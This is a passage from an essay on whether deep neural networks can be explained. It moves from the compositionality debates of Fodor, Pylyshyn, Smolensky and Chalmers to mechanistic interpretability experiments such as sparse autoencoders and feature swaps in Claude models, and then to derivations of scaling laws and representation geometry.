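2. There is no semantics unless one can run the composition of meanings backwards, from the whole to its parts.
3. Nobody can run the composition backwards in a deep neural network.

Saba credits the first premise to Browne and Swift and the other two to Fodor and Pylyshyn. He supports the third with an example adapted from Browne and Swift. Suppose a neuron generally responds to hubcaps. Someone might explain that the network labelled a picture "building" because this neuron's activation was 0.32, and that the label would have been "car" had the activation been 0.87. Saba objects that the separate contributions of the inputs are lost when the neuron adds them up, since even with only two inputs, infinitely many combinations of inputs and weights give 0.87.

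This is true for somebody who sees only the output, but the weights of a trained network are fixed, and an experimenter can record every activation. If the weights are 0.5 and 0.3 and the inputs are 1.2 and 0.9, the contributions must have been 0.60 and 0.27. The output of the machine with the tape isn't enough by itself either, since nobody can tell from "A" alone whether it came from "A and B" or from "A and C". We can trace the machine's inference because the earlier expression is still on the tape, and we can trace a network's computation in the same way from a log of its activations.

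Saba also grants that a group of hidden units usually represents some salient feature, such as a cat's whiskers. This is hard to reconcile with his conclusion that no collection of neurons has a meaning anyone could recover. His better point is that later layers receive only the sum of the contributions, not each one separately. If a network adds its pattern for John to its pattern for Mary, it may seem that no later layer could respond to John in particular.

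### Symbols as approximations

Connectionists had an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn that accepts part of their complaint. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) proposed that the exact laws of a network are the numerical equations for its units, and that an everyday concept corresponds to a pattern over many units rather than to a single one. Each unit takes part in many such patterns. One can also describe the network in terms of concepts, but that description is generally incomplete, informal or imprecise. Smolensky compares the two levels to quantum and classical mechanics.

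In a debate in 1984, Pylyshyn suggested that one could find a network's representation of coffee by taking its representation of a cup with coffee and subtracting that of a cup without coffee. Smolensky tried this on an imagined network whose units stand for simple features. The remaining features include a hot liquid, a burnt odour, a brown liquid with a flat top, and a brown liquid touching porcelain, which together represent coffee as it occurs in a cup. Starting from a can of coffee, or a man with coffee, would leave a different pattern. These patterns are similar enough for the network to process them similarly, but no single item recurs in all of them as the word "coffee" recurs in sentences.

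A small model shows how closely a description in terms of symbols can approximate what a network does. Smolensky and Mary Riley built a network that answers questions about one electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if a resistor increases. Many of its units each encode one combination of changes that the laws of circuits allow, but no unit contains Ohm's law, the rule that relates voltage, current and resistance. Given a well-posed problem and unlimited time, the network always finds the correct answer, just as it would if it applied the laws as explicit rules. If the information is contradictory, it settles on an answer that satisfies as many of the constraints as possible, even if that answer violates Ohm's law.

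If trained networks are like this, the critics are right that they contain no exact symbols, but explanation may still be possible. Engineers don't need quantum mechanics to explain why a bridge stands. Anyone explaining a network in terms of concepts would need to state where the explanation holds and how far off it can be, and Smolensky makes finding those limits one of the main jobs of his theory. The circuit is a favourable case, however, because Riley and Smolensky put the knowledge in by hand and so knew which laws to compare the network with. For a network trained on photographs, somebody has to discover the approximate laws first.

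In his 1989 book *Microcognition*, the philosopher Andy Clark introduced the term "semantically transparent" for systems whose processes operate on items that match up neatly with the concepts we use to describe what the system does. Unlike Smolensky's coffee network, a payroll program that keeps each salary in its own variable is transparent in this sense.

In a transparent system, a description in everyday concepts also describes the mechanism. Without transparency, such a description can predict what the system does without describing how it works. Smolensky describes a network with 40 units for features of rooms, whose connections he and his colleagues computed from people's descriptions of imagined rooms. Given a ceiling and an oven as input, the network activates the unit for a coffee pot but not the one for a computer. Saying that the network takes the room for a kitchen predicts its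 outputs well, but it has no unit for any kind of room. "Kitchen" refers to a region of states towards which the network tends to settle.

Whether a network is transparent also depends on which concepts one tries to match to its units. The units of the room network match "oven" and "ceiling". A network that is opaque in its users' vocabulary might be transparent in a finer or less familiar one, so units that don't match everyday concepts aren't evidence that the network has no meaningful parts.

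### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, argues that Fodor and Pylyshyn's reasoning proves too much, and does not concede that networks lack symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn show that a network with one node for each concept has no constituents, then add that spreading the concepts over many units changes nothing relevant. Together, these two steps would imply that no network has constituents, even one wired to work as a symbolic computer, which everybody agrees does have them.

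Chalmers compares them to a scientist who proves that life cannot arise on any planet and, when reminded of Earth, says that she only meant the others. If no step of the proof mentions Earth, the proof can't exempt Earth, and a change that exempts Earth might exempt other planets too. Chalmers allows that the argument can be read as a general claim that only symbolic systems can compose meanings. That reading allows the exception, but he thinks the argument then assumes what it was supposed to prove.

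Chalmers traces the mistake to the assumption that a network must always represent a concept with the same units. Under that assumption, a network could represent "John loves the girl" only by switching on the units for John, loving and the girl, and it would represent "the girl loves John" in the same way. Just as a symbol can appear anywhere in a symbolic computer's memory, a pattern in a network can move to different units, and it can also change its form according to its role.

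One of his examples is a method that Smolensky published in 1990, and a toy version of it fits in a few lines. Let the pair of numbers (1, 2) stand for John and (3, 1) for Mary. To mark the one who loves, write the pair twice. To mark the one who is loved, write the pair once and then again with the signs reversed. Then add the results:

John loves Mary: (1, 2, 1, 2) + (3, 1, −3, −1) = (4, 3, −2, 1)

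Mary loves John: (3, 1, 3, 1) + (1, 2, −1, −2) = (4, 3, 2, −1)

The two sums differ, even though none of the four numbers in either sum belongs to John or Mary alone. Averaging the first half of a sum with its second half recovers the lover. For the first sentence, (4 − 2)/2 is 1 and (3 + 1)/2 is 2, which is John. Subtracting the second half from the first and dividing by two gives (3, 1), which is Mary. Both operations are weighted sums, so a single layer of a network could perform them, and later layers can then respond to John in particular.

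As Saba says, someone who saw only (4, 3, −2, 1) could split it in infinitely many ways, but someone who knows the scheme can split it in only one. The third premise therefore does not follow from how addition works. Its truth depends on whether trained networks use such a scheme and whether researchers can identify it.

Training is unlikely to produce anything as tidy as the toy scheme. In a network that Jeffrey Elman trained around 1990 to predict the next word of a sentence, each occurrence of a word had its own internal pattern, which depended on the words before it. Such a pattern is closer to Smolensky's coffee example than to a symbol. However, Chalmers reports that networks can operate directly on compressed codes for whole sentences, turning active sentences into passive ones without first unpacking them into words. If so, a network can use a sentence's structure even though the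 code does not contain the sentence's constituents in the way that "John loves Mary" contains "Mary".

*Connectionist Languages of Thought* (1991) defends Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument against the first version of Chalmers's reply, and against Smolensky and Clark, but concludes that the argument fails for another reason. For explanation, though, Chalmers only needs to be right that a distributed pattern can have recoverable structure.

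### Labels in symbolic programs

Saba assumes that symbolic programs have the semantics that networks lack. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, disputes this in the post *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. His example is a standard causal diagram in which the season affects rain and sprinkler use, either of which can wet the pavement, which makes it slippery. The labels make the diagram look easy to understand, but its mathematics doesn't use them. The same code could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. If we replace the labels with random strings, the program runs as before, but we no longer know what it is about.

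Wentworth thinks interpreting a system means connecting its internal quantities to things in the world. A variable called "tree" may not track trees, and we would have to check, as we would for a neuron. He even suggests that networks have the advantage of making our ignorance obvious.

Symbols drive a computer through their form. If we replaced "Mary" with "X17" everywhere in a program and its data, the program would run as before. This is consistent with Fodor and Pylyshyn's contrast between the symbols that drive a computer and the labels on a network's nodes, which don't affect how the network runs. A symbolic program therefore provides a visible division into parts, which a network doesn't automatically provide, but it doesn't guarantee what those parts refer to.

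One commenter on the post thought the title went too far. If a probabilistic program solves a problem with 5 unlabelled quantities and a network needs 5,000, the program is easier to interpret. If the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is interpretable in practice. The commenter suggested claiming only that logical and probabilistic systems can be inscrutable messes too. This seems right, and it suggests that a system's size matters more than whether it uses symbols.

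Labels also carry some information about how a system was built. Fodor and Pylyshyn note that designers wire a labelled network to fit the meanings of its labels, and the same holds for programs. Whoever named a variable "sprinkler" presumably connected it to data about sprinklers. The name is therefore decent evidence of what the variable means, but an investigator can't rely on it once training has changed the system, and nobody labels the hidden units of a trained network anyway.

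### What systematicity now means

Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge was partly a prediction that networks would struggle to be systematic unless they implemented symbols. The philosopher Matthieu Queloz (2025) thinks the challenge has lost most of its force. In *Explainability Through Systematicity*, he cites the progress of language models and a 2023 *Nature* paper by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, who trained a network on many tasks so that it learned how to learn new combinations. Saba's version of the prediction has held up less well. He wrote that networks would in theory need infinitely many examples to learn the template in which some human likes some entity, but language models have seen finitely many and use the template without trouble.

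This creates a difficulty for Saba. Fodor and Pylyshyn inferred internal constituents from systematic behaviour. If that inference is sound and language models behave systematically, the models contain constituents for an investigator to recover. If it is unsound, it gives no reason to think that a system without constituents must fall short. A defender could still insist that the models are not systematic enough for the inference to apply, but the disagreement would then be about degree.

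There are independent reasons to doubt the inference. Fodor regarded systematicity as an empirical fact. He thought a mind that could think "Mary loves John" but not "John loves Mary" was conceivable, but that no such minds happen to exist. Others regard systematicity as part of what we mean by having a thought. Queloz, in *Beyond Interpretability and Explainability*, adapts an example of Clark's about a robot that can only say "The cat is on the mat", and does so whenever it faces a cat on a mat. Few people would say that the robot has any thoughts. If we only call something a thinker when it is systematic, we can infer little about the inner workings of thinkers from the fact that they are all systematic.

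Queloz argues that the old debate has hidden a more demanding ideal. Being able to recombine the parts of a thought is what he calls microsystematicity. Macrosystematicity concerns whether a whole body of statements hangs together, and he gives it five dimensions:

- consistency, or the absence of contradictions
- coherence, meaning that the statements support one another
- comprehensiveness, or the absence of gaps
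- principledness, meaning that particular claims fall under general principles
- parsimony, meaning that the principles are few

A language model can explain its answer in perfect English and then contradict that explanation in its next answer, or produce a new principle for every case. Queloz calls the task of building networks that avoid such failures the hard systematicity challenge. He adds that how systematic a model needs to be depends on what we need it for.

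This changes what counts as success, because Queloz mainly asks why we should accept an output, which he distinguishes from how the machinery produced it. One can test a model's statements for consistency without examining its internals, and a model with no internal symbols could pass. The test can't replace an investigation of the mechanism, because the reasons a model gives may be consistent and still differ from whatever produced its answers. A model that met the last two demands could, however, be partly described by its few principles, which bears on whether its behaviour has a compact description.

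### Which premises evidence could refute

Saba's first premise, that explanation requires semantics, is conceptual, so no experiment could refute it, but there is a good case for it. A popular way to explain a decision is to state what would have changed it, such as that a bank would have offered a loan if the applicant's income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. Browne and Swift pointed out that such explanations differ little from adversarial examples, in which an invisible change to a picture makes a network misclassify it. It may be true that slightly altering certain pixels would have produced the answer "car", but nobody learns much from that, because the alteration means nothing to us. The premise is therefore plausible for explanations of single outputs, but it is false if a general law of training also counts as an explanation.

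The second premise, that semantics requires reversible composition, is also mostly conceptual, and it is too strong even for Fodor. The name "Mary" has meaning but no meaningful parts, so it has no composition to reverse. Queloz reports that Fodor held that basic concepts get their content solely from their relation to things in the environment. On that theory, a neuron could stand for hubcaps because of how it responds to hubcaps, regardless of which sum produced its activation.

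Philosophers such as Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom hold that a detector that responds to one kind of thing supplies only a label until somebody understands what follows from something being of that kind. A researcher who agrees would also have to find out what the network does with the hubcap signal, and whether raising it makes "car" a more likely answer. Nothing in their view makes this extra work impossible.

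The third premise remains, and later findings could refute it. It would be false of a trained network if researchers could divide its activations into parts, say what each part stands for, and show that changing one part alters the output as they would expect from its supposed meaning. Most researchers who attempt this look for directions in the activations, much like the pairs of numbers for John and Mary. Saba's remark about infinitely many decompositions still applies to their work. A pattern can always be split up in some way, so they need evidence that the network itself uses the split they have found.

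## The view that networks contain meaningful parts that can be recovered

In 2020, a group at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, proposed to study a trained network the way early biologists studied tissue under a microscope, one small piece at a time. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made three claims, which they called speculative:

1. Features are the basic units of a network. A feature is a property of the input, such as a curve or a floppy ear, and it corresponds to a direction in a layer's activations. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, the units that each compute one activation.
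2. Weights connect features into circuits, which carry out identifiable steps.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks.

They modelled this list on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of those claims survive in modern biology, but the other, about how cells form, was badly wrong. Researchers now call this kind of work mechanistic interpretability, and it makes the best case that trained networks allow semantic explanations.

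### Reading an image network

Olah and colleagues spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons, and took their examples from InceptionV1, a network trained to label photographs. Their most thorough evidence concerned neurons that respond to curves. The photographs that activated such a neuron most strongly showed curves at one particular angle. When the researchers rotated these photographs, the activation gradually faded and the neuron for the next angle became active instead. The weights were further evidence, since each of these neurons receives input from simpler curve-detecting neurons in an earlier layer, and the positive weights between them form the shape of a curve. The researchers then used what they had learned to set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, and the result behaved much like the original. They had built a small part of a network without training it,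 which Lillicrap and Kording had thought might one day be possible for whole networks.

The method can find parts that the researchers did not expect. Anyone might guess that an image network would detect curves, but the team did not anticipate what they named high-low frequency detectors. These neurons respond when one side of an image patch has fine detail and the other side is smooth, which often happens at the edge of an object in front of a blurred background.

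Claims about circuits can also be refuted, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes this kind of test part of the definition of a mechanistic explanation. The claim that features recur across networks had the least support. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in several networks, including some trained on other collections of photographs, but called this evidence anecdotal. If the claim is false, researchers may have to start again with every new network, although the other two claims could still be true.

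Circuits are only one way to describe a mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions studies from the 1990s in which researchers sorted the activations of recurrent networks into distinct states. They could then describe a network as a finite-state automaton, which moves from one state to another as it reads each symbol.

### Why single neurons mislead

Many neurons have no single meaning. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues found no shared property that would explain this. If a neuron with five unrelated meanings feeds into another neuron with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can examine separately.

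Olah and colleagues found a clue to the cause in how the network handles cars. One layer has a neuron that detects cars from wheels at the bottom of an image patch and windows at the top. The next layer has no such neuron, and the car signal is spread over several neurons that mostly respond to other things, especially dogs. The researchers called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

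A small example shows how this can work. Suppose that two neurons have to represent three features, A, B and C. We can give each feature a direction of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two of them:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

When several features are present, the activations are the sum of their directions. A later layer reads a feature by multiplying each of the two activations by the corresponding number in that feature's direction and adding the products.

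| Features present | Activations | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only A is present, replacing the negative readings with zero, as many networks do, gives exactly the right answer. If A and B occur together, both their readings drop to half, and if all three features occur, they cancel out. The scheme therefore works only when the features rarely occur together. The first neuron would be confusing to look at alone, because its value is 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C.

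A layer of two neurons has room for only two directions at right angles, which would not interfere with each other. Olah and colleagues note that the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so a larger layer could hold far more features than it has neurons, with little interference.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

If a network stores features in superposition, an investigator can record the sums but has to work out the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that does this. It takes the first network's activations, x, and computes a longer list of feature strengths f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, none of them negative. It then rebuilds the activations from these strengths:

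x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here d₁, d₂ and d₃ are directions of length 1. Training adjusts the directions, and the weights that compute the strengths, to make the following loss as small as possible on average over many inputs:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second penalises the total strength of the features, and λ is a number that sets how much this matters. Together they push the autoencoder to rebuild each set of activations from only a few features. (If the directions could have any length, the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making them longer and the strengths smaller.)

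The example with two neurons shows why the penalty is necessary. The directions A, B and C add up to zero, so there are infinitely many ways to rebuild (1, 0). For example, we can use A alone at strength 1, or A at strength 2 with B and C each at strength 1. Both are exact, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second.

The penalty also helps the autoencoder find the directions themselves. Rebuilding (1, 0) exactly from directions of length 1 takes a total strength of at least 1, and it takes exactly 1 only when the direction used points straight at (1, 0). So if A, B and C always occur one at a time, an autoencoder with room for three directions gets the lowest loss by learning A, B and C. The assumption that few features are present at once narrows Saba's infinitely many ways of splitting a sum. Researchers dispute how much the resulting features reflect the network and how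 much they reflect this assumption.

Researchers label each of the autoencoder's features after looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, has invested heavily in this approach. Its researchers extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer language model in 2023 and from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in 2024, according to RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a feed of the company's interpretability papers.

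### When a pattern represents something

A label is only a guess about what a feature stands for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapt three criteria from a 2023 paper by Jacqueline Harding for deciding whether the guess is right. A pattern of activations represents a property if it meets all of them:

- **Information.** The pattern correlates with the property, closely enough that somebody could train a classifier, called a probe, to detect the property from the pattern.
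- **Use.** The network relies on this information, so its performance on the relevant task gets worse when an experimenter removes the information from the activations.
- **Misrepresentation.** The pattern can be wrong. If an experimenter copies it from an input that has the property into the processing of an input that lacks it, the network becomes predictably more likely to treat the second input as if it had the property.

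The misrepresentation criterion separates representations from mere signs, such as smoke, which can't misrepresent fire. A map meets the criterion because it can show a bridge that doesn't exist. Information is the weakest of the three criteria, because activations may carry plenty of information that the network never uses.

### A two-step fact

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for representations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They prompted it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered "Austin". The model might have first identified the state as Texas, or it might have memorised a direct link from Dallas and "capital" to Austin. Both routes would give the same answer.

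To find out, the researchers built a substitute for the model in which about 30 million features replace the neurons. They obtained these features by training a relative of the sparse autoencoder to reproduce what the neurons compute. They could then draw a graph for a particular prompt, showing which features strengthen or weaken which others. They dropped the minor features and manually grouped those with related meanings. In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote the answer "Austin". The graph also contains a path from Dallas to "Austin" that skips the Texas features, so the model seems to use both routes at once.

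Since the graph describes the substitute, the researchers tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named capitals of other states, while the features for saying a capital hardly changed. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model continued the sentence with something other than a capital.

In the most telling experiment, the researchers ran a similar prompt about Oakland and noted which features stood for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California.

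This meets the misrepresentation criterion, because the model continued as though Dallas were in California. A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced that answer. The researchers also fixed their labels and groupings before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust their explanation to fit the results. Swapping in places that are not American states sometimes required a stronger intervention, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into the circuit.

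Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that the published cases are a biased sample of successes, and that even these cover only a small fraction of what happens in the model. The Dallas case shows that a large language model can contain meaningful parts that people can find, but it is weak evidence about how much of the model consists of them. The method may have failed on the other three quarters because it is crude or because such parts are missing, and we can't tell which from the success rate.

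### A test on many prompts

Better evidence came in July 2026, when Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The researchers used a technique called the Jacobian lens, which does not need a second network. For each word in the model's vocabulary and each layer, it finds the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that word, either immediately or later in the text. The calculation starts from a matrix of derivatives:

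J = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(activations at this layer)

The average covers many positions in a thousand texts. It is meant to capture which outputs a pattern generally makes more likely, rather than the pattern's effect in one context.

In one test, the researchers prompted the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The direction for "spider" was strongly active in the middle layers, although the word occurred in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and left everything else alone, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

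They repeated this with 50 two-step questions, each time replacing the intermediate concept with a random one of the same kind. The model's top answer changed to fit the replacement in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These rates are not comparable with the quarter that Lindsey and colleagues reported, since questions with a known one-word intermediate step are a favourable case. But they come from a whole set of questions rather than a few selected successes, so it is hard to dismiss the Dallas result as a lucky find.

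To check whether the swap changes the answer only because the direction for "spider" already contains a little of "8", the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17 percent, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has worked out "8".

Another of their experiments shows why finding information about a concept in a network doesn't establish that the network uses it. For 90 two-step questions, they built a probe for the intermediate concept, such as China, by averaging the activations from many prompts that imply it. They then split each probe into a part made of Jacobian lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for only 10–15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder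 did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers also held the lens directions for the concept fixed. A researcher who relied on correlation alone would therefore have focused mostly on the remainder, which had almost no independent effect on the answer.

The remainder may still affect other tasks. In a further experiment, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model's answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model evidently represents the passage's language in more than one form. An explanation that the direction means "Spanish" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which tasks depend on that direction.

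*J-Space*, an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, sets out to reproduce a small example on an openly available model. But the lens has limits. Typically only around 25 of its directions are meaningfully active at a time, and they never account for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. It can identify only concepts that have a single entry in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. The researchers could not make sense of some of its readings.

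Other methods give fuller descriptions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a model to describe activations in ordinary sentences. Sentences can express relations between concepts, which a list of words can't, but they are more likely to include things that are not in the activations.

### Why there should be anything to find

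Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a general reason to expect results like these. The world has regularities that let us describe it briefly, and training data contain them too. A network that handles new cases well must have learned some of these regularities, whereas a network trained on randomised data can memorise its examples but has no regularities to generalise from. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that the workings of a network that generalises contain an implicit explanation of its outputs, which researchers can extract rather than invent. They call this the Explanatory View, and the idealised explanation inside the network its "ur-explanation", after the German prefix for "original".

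Ayonrinde and Jaburi support this view with an argument from the philosophy of science. Hilary Putnam held that the success of science would be a miracle unless its theories were at least approximately true and the things they describe, such as electrons, existed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network's accurate predictions about new cases would also be a miracle if nothing inside it corresponded even roughly to things and laws in the world.

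This seems right, but it doesn't show that networks contain meaningful parts. The sine-wave network of Hasson and colleagues seems to have predicted new points by interpolation, which is nothing miraculous. It had captured the regularity, but not necessarily as separate parts that a researcher could label. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some networks memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty heuristics, and they treat it as a further conjecture that people could understand whatever a network has learned. The Explanatory View makes it reasonable to search for meaningful parts, but the swaps of Texas and "spider" are much stronger evidence that some exist.

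### Matching outputs and matching steps

If a network contains an explanation of its own outputs, a researcher's account can predict every output and still be wrong about how the network produces them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An account is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer, over a given range of inputs.

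The Dallas prompt illustrates the difference. "The model has memorised that the answer is Austin" and "the model works out Texas first" fit its behaviour on that prompt equally well, but only an account that includes Texas lets us predict what happens when somebody replaces Texas with California. Similarly, "the model adds the numbers" leaves out the separate circuits that Lindsey and colleagues found for computing the last digit and the rough size of the result.

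Nobody has the ur-explanation, so researchers can't check an account against it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reply that the argument from miracles also applies here. If an account keeps predicting the activations at every layer, and the patterns it describes meet the three criteria for a representation, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the account were badly wrong. They admit that the statistical tests researchers use may be far too weak to support this conclusion. Lindsey and colleagues raise a related problem with interventions. In their experiments, the way the intervention works guarantees that some effects on the features agree with the graph, so they put most trust in changes to the model's output.

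Faithfulness alone is also too easy to achieve, since a complete record of the calculation matches the network at each step. A useful semantic explanation has to be far shorter than that record, and it is not clear how often an explanation can be both short and faithful. Lindsey and colleagues report that a faithful description of even a simple answer apparently needs an overwhelmingly large graph. Their diagram that runs from Dallas through Texas to Austin is readable because they left out most of that graph.

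## The view that networks are explained by laws of training and structure

If faithfully explaining one simple answer takes a graph too large to read, it may be better to look for an explanation outside the finished network. Lillicrap and Kording proposed explaining how a network comes about. They point out that researchers already do this when they publish one. The papers on the image network AlexNet and the Go program AlphaGo point to the training data and give the architecture, loss function and learning rule in a handful of equations. Apart from the data, which nobody could convey to another person, these descriptions are short.

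For the same reason, they advise neuroscientists to study how brains learn. The human genome holds at most about 6 billion bits, many of them redundant, which limits how complicated the inherited rules for building a brain can be.

Someone who knows how a network was trained can change the data or the loss to get a network for a different task, whereas someone who has only the weights can do little except run the network on its original task. But it is possible to know the whole training procedure without being able to predict its result. Simon and colleagues want laws that connect the two, and note that engineers still find most of their training methods by trial and error.

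Some of these laws concern the training process alone. Suppose the loss is ½sw², where w is the only weight and s measures how sharply the loss curves. The gradient is sw, so each step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηs. If s is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, and the weight overshoots the minimum by more each time. Real networks have many weights and a far more complicated loss, but when experimenters computed every step from the full dataset, the sharpest curvature typically rose to about 2/η and stayed there. Theorists can explain why it stops at that value, but they cannot yet explain why it rises in realistic networks.

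### Scaling laws and the statistics of language

The best-known laws relate a network's loss to the number of its weights, the amount of training data and the computing power spent on training. When data are the limiting factor, the law is

L(P) − L∞ ∝ P^(−α),

where P is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, and ∝ means "is proportional to". AI companies use such curves to plan large training runs, but the exponent α has come from fitting the curve to measurements. Simon and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no framework could robustly predict these exponents in advance across realistic settings.

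Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, made a start by deriving α from two properties of text. One is how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as more of the preceding text becomes available. If Hₙ is the uncertainty that remains after seeing n tokens, then Hₙ − H∞ is roughly proportional to n^(−γ). The other is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance n between them, which is roughly as n^(−β). The derivation goes as follows:

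1. A correlation estimated from P tokens has a random error of about 1/√P. A model can therefore detect the correlation between tokens n apart only if n^(−β) is larger than that, up to a constant.
2. Solving for n gives the longest usable distance, n* ∝ P^(1/(2β)).
3. If the model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, its remaining excess loss is proportional to (n*)^(−γ), which is P^(−γ/(2β)).

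So α = γ/(2β), with no free parameters. The researchers then trained models from scratch on increasingly large portions of TinyStories (short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) and WikiText (Wikipedia articles).

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| β | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted α | 0.172 to 0.198 | 0.116 to 0.166 |
| Measured α, five smallest datasets | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
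| Measured α, all datasets in the fit | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

At the central predictions, halving the excess loss takes about 42 times as much data for TinyStories and about 140 times as much for WikiText. The predictions agree well with the measurements, especially for a formula with no adjustable numbers, although the agreement on TinyStories gets worse as the fit includes larger datasets. The theory also predicts that the loss curves for different context lengths fall onto a single curve when both axes are rescaled using γ and β. They did, except that for LLaMA-type models a β of about 0.65 lined the curves up better than the measured 0.88.

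The prediction depends partly on a trained model, because long contexts recur too rarely in the text to measure Hₙ directly. Cagnetta and colleagues instead estimated γ from the losses of a well-trained model. Several architectures gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. A bigger limitation is that the usable distance in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens, while commercial models train on trillions of tokens and handle contexts of more than 100,000.

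*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) offers a rival derivation that starts from Zipf's law, by which a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) offer another in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*. They combine Zipf's law with a limit on the width of a toy model, and their predicted curves closely match measurements on real text. Cagnetta and colleagues mention experiments in which power laws appeared even though the data contained none. A power law is therefore weak evidence for any one mechanism, and a theory has to predict the right exponent to be well supported.

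Zipf's law describes the same kind of heavy tail that makes a full list of rules so long. A heavy tail can therefore rule out a short description of everything a network has learned, even when the network's average loss follows a short formula.

### Shapes predicted from word counts

Structural theories can also explain the activations inside a network. Researchers had noticed that in language models the activations for the twelve months lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order, while those for historical years form a long curve with ripples. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derived both shapes from word counts.

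The explanation starts from a symmetry in the data. In English Wikipedia, how often two months appear near each other, compared with chance, depends mainly on how many months apart they are. Word-embedding models, which give each word a list of numbers, learn only from such counts. Training adjusts the lists so that multiplying two of them entry by entry and adding the products roughly gives the chance-adjusted count for that pair of words. For the months, these sums must then depend mainly on the gap, as they do for evenly spaced points on a circle. If month m gets the pair (cos 30m°, sin 30m°), the sum for two months is cos(30° × gap), which is 0.87 for neighbours, 0 for months three apart and −1 for months six apart.

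A single circle does not reproduce the real counts exactly, so the full solution adds further pairs of numbers that go round twice a year, three times a year and so on. If the counts fall off exponentially with the gap, the size of the nth wave is approximately proportional to

aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²kₙ²)),

where kₙ = πn is the wave's frequency and σ sets how slowly the counts fall off. Faster waves are smaller, which is why a plot of the two largest components shows a plain circle. Years do not wrap round, so their waves have less regular frequencies and form an open curve. The ripples come from the faster waves.

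Karkada and colleagues estimated σ from Wikipedia and compared the predicted curves with word embeddings and with the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The shapes matched well. The researchers calculated the embeddings directly from the table of counts, so that match mainly tests whether the counts have the assumed symmetry. The match with Gemma is a better test because the derivation does not cover deep networks that predict the next token.

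Researchers knew about the circle and the ripples before the theory existed, but the theory also made new predictions. Plotting any two components of the years against each other should give a Lissajous curve, the looping figure made by plotting one sine wave against another. The squared error in estimating the year from the r largest components should fall roughly as 1/r. Both predictions held for the Wikipedia embeddings.

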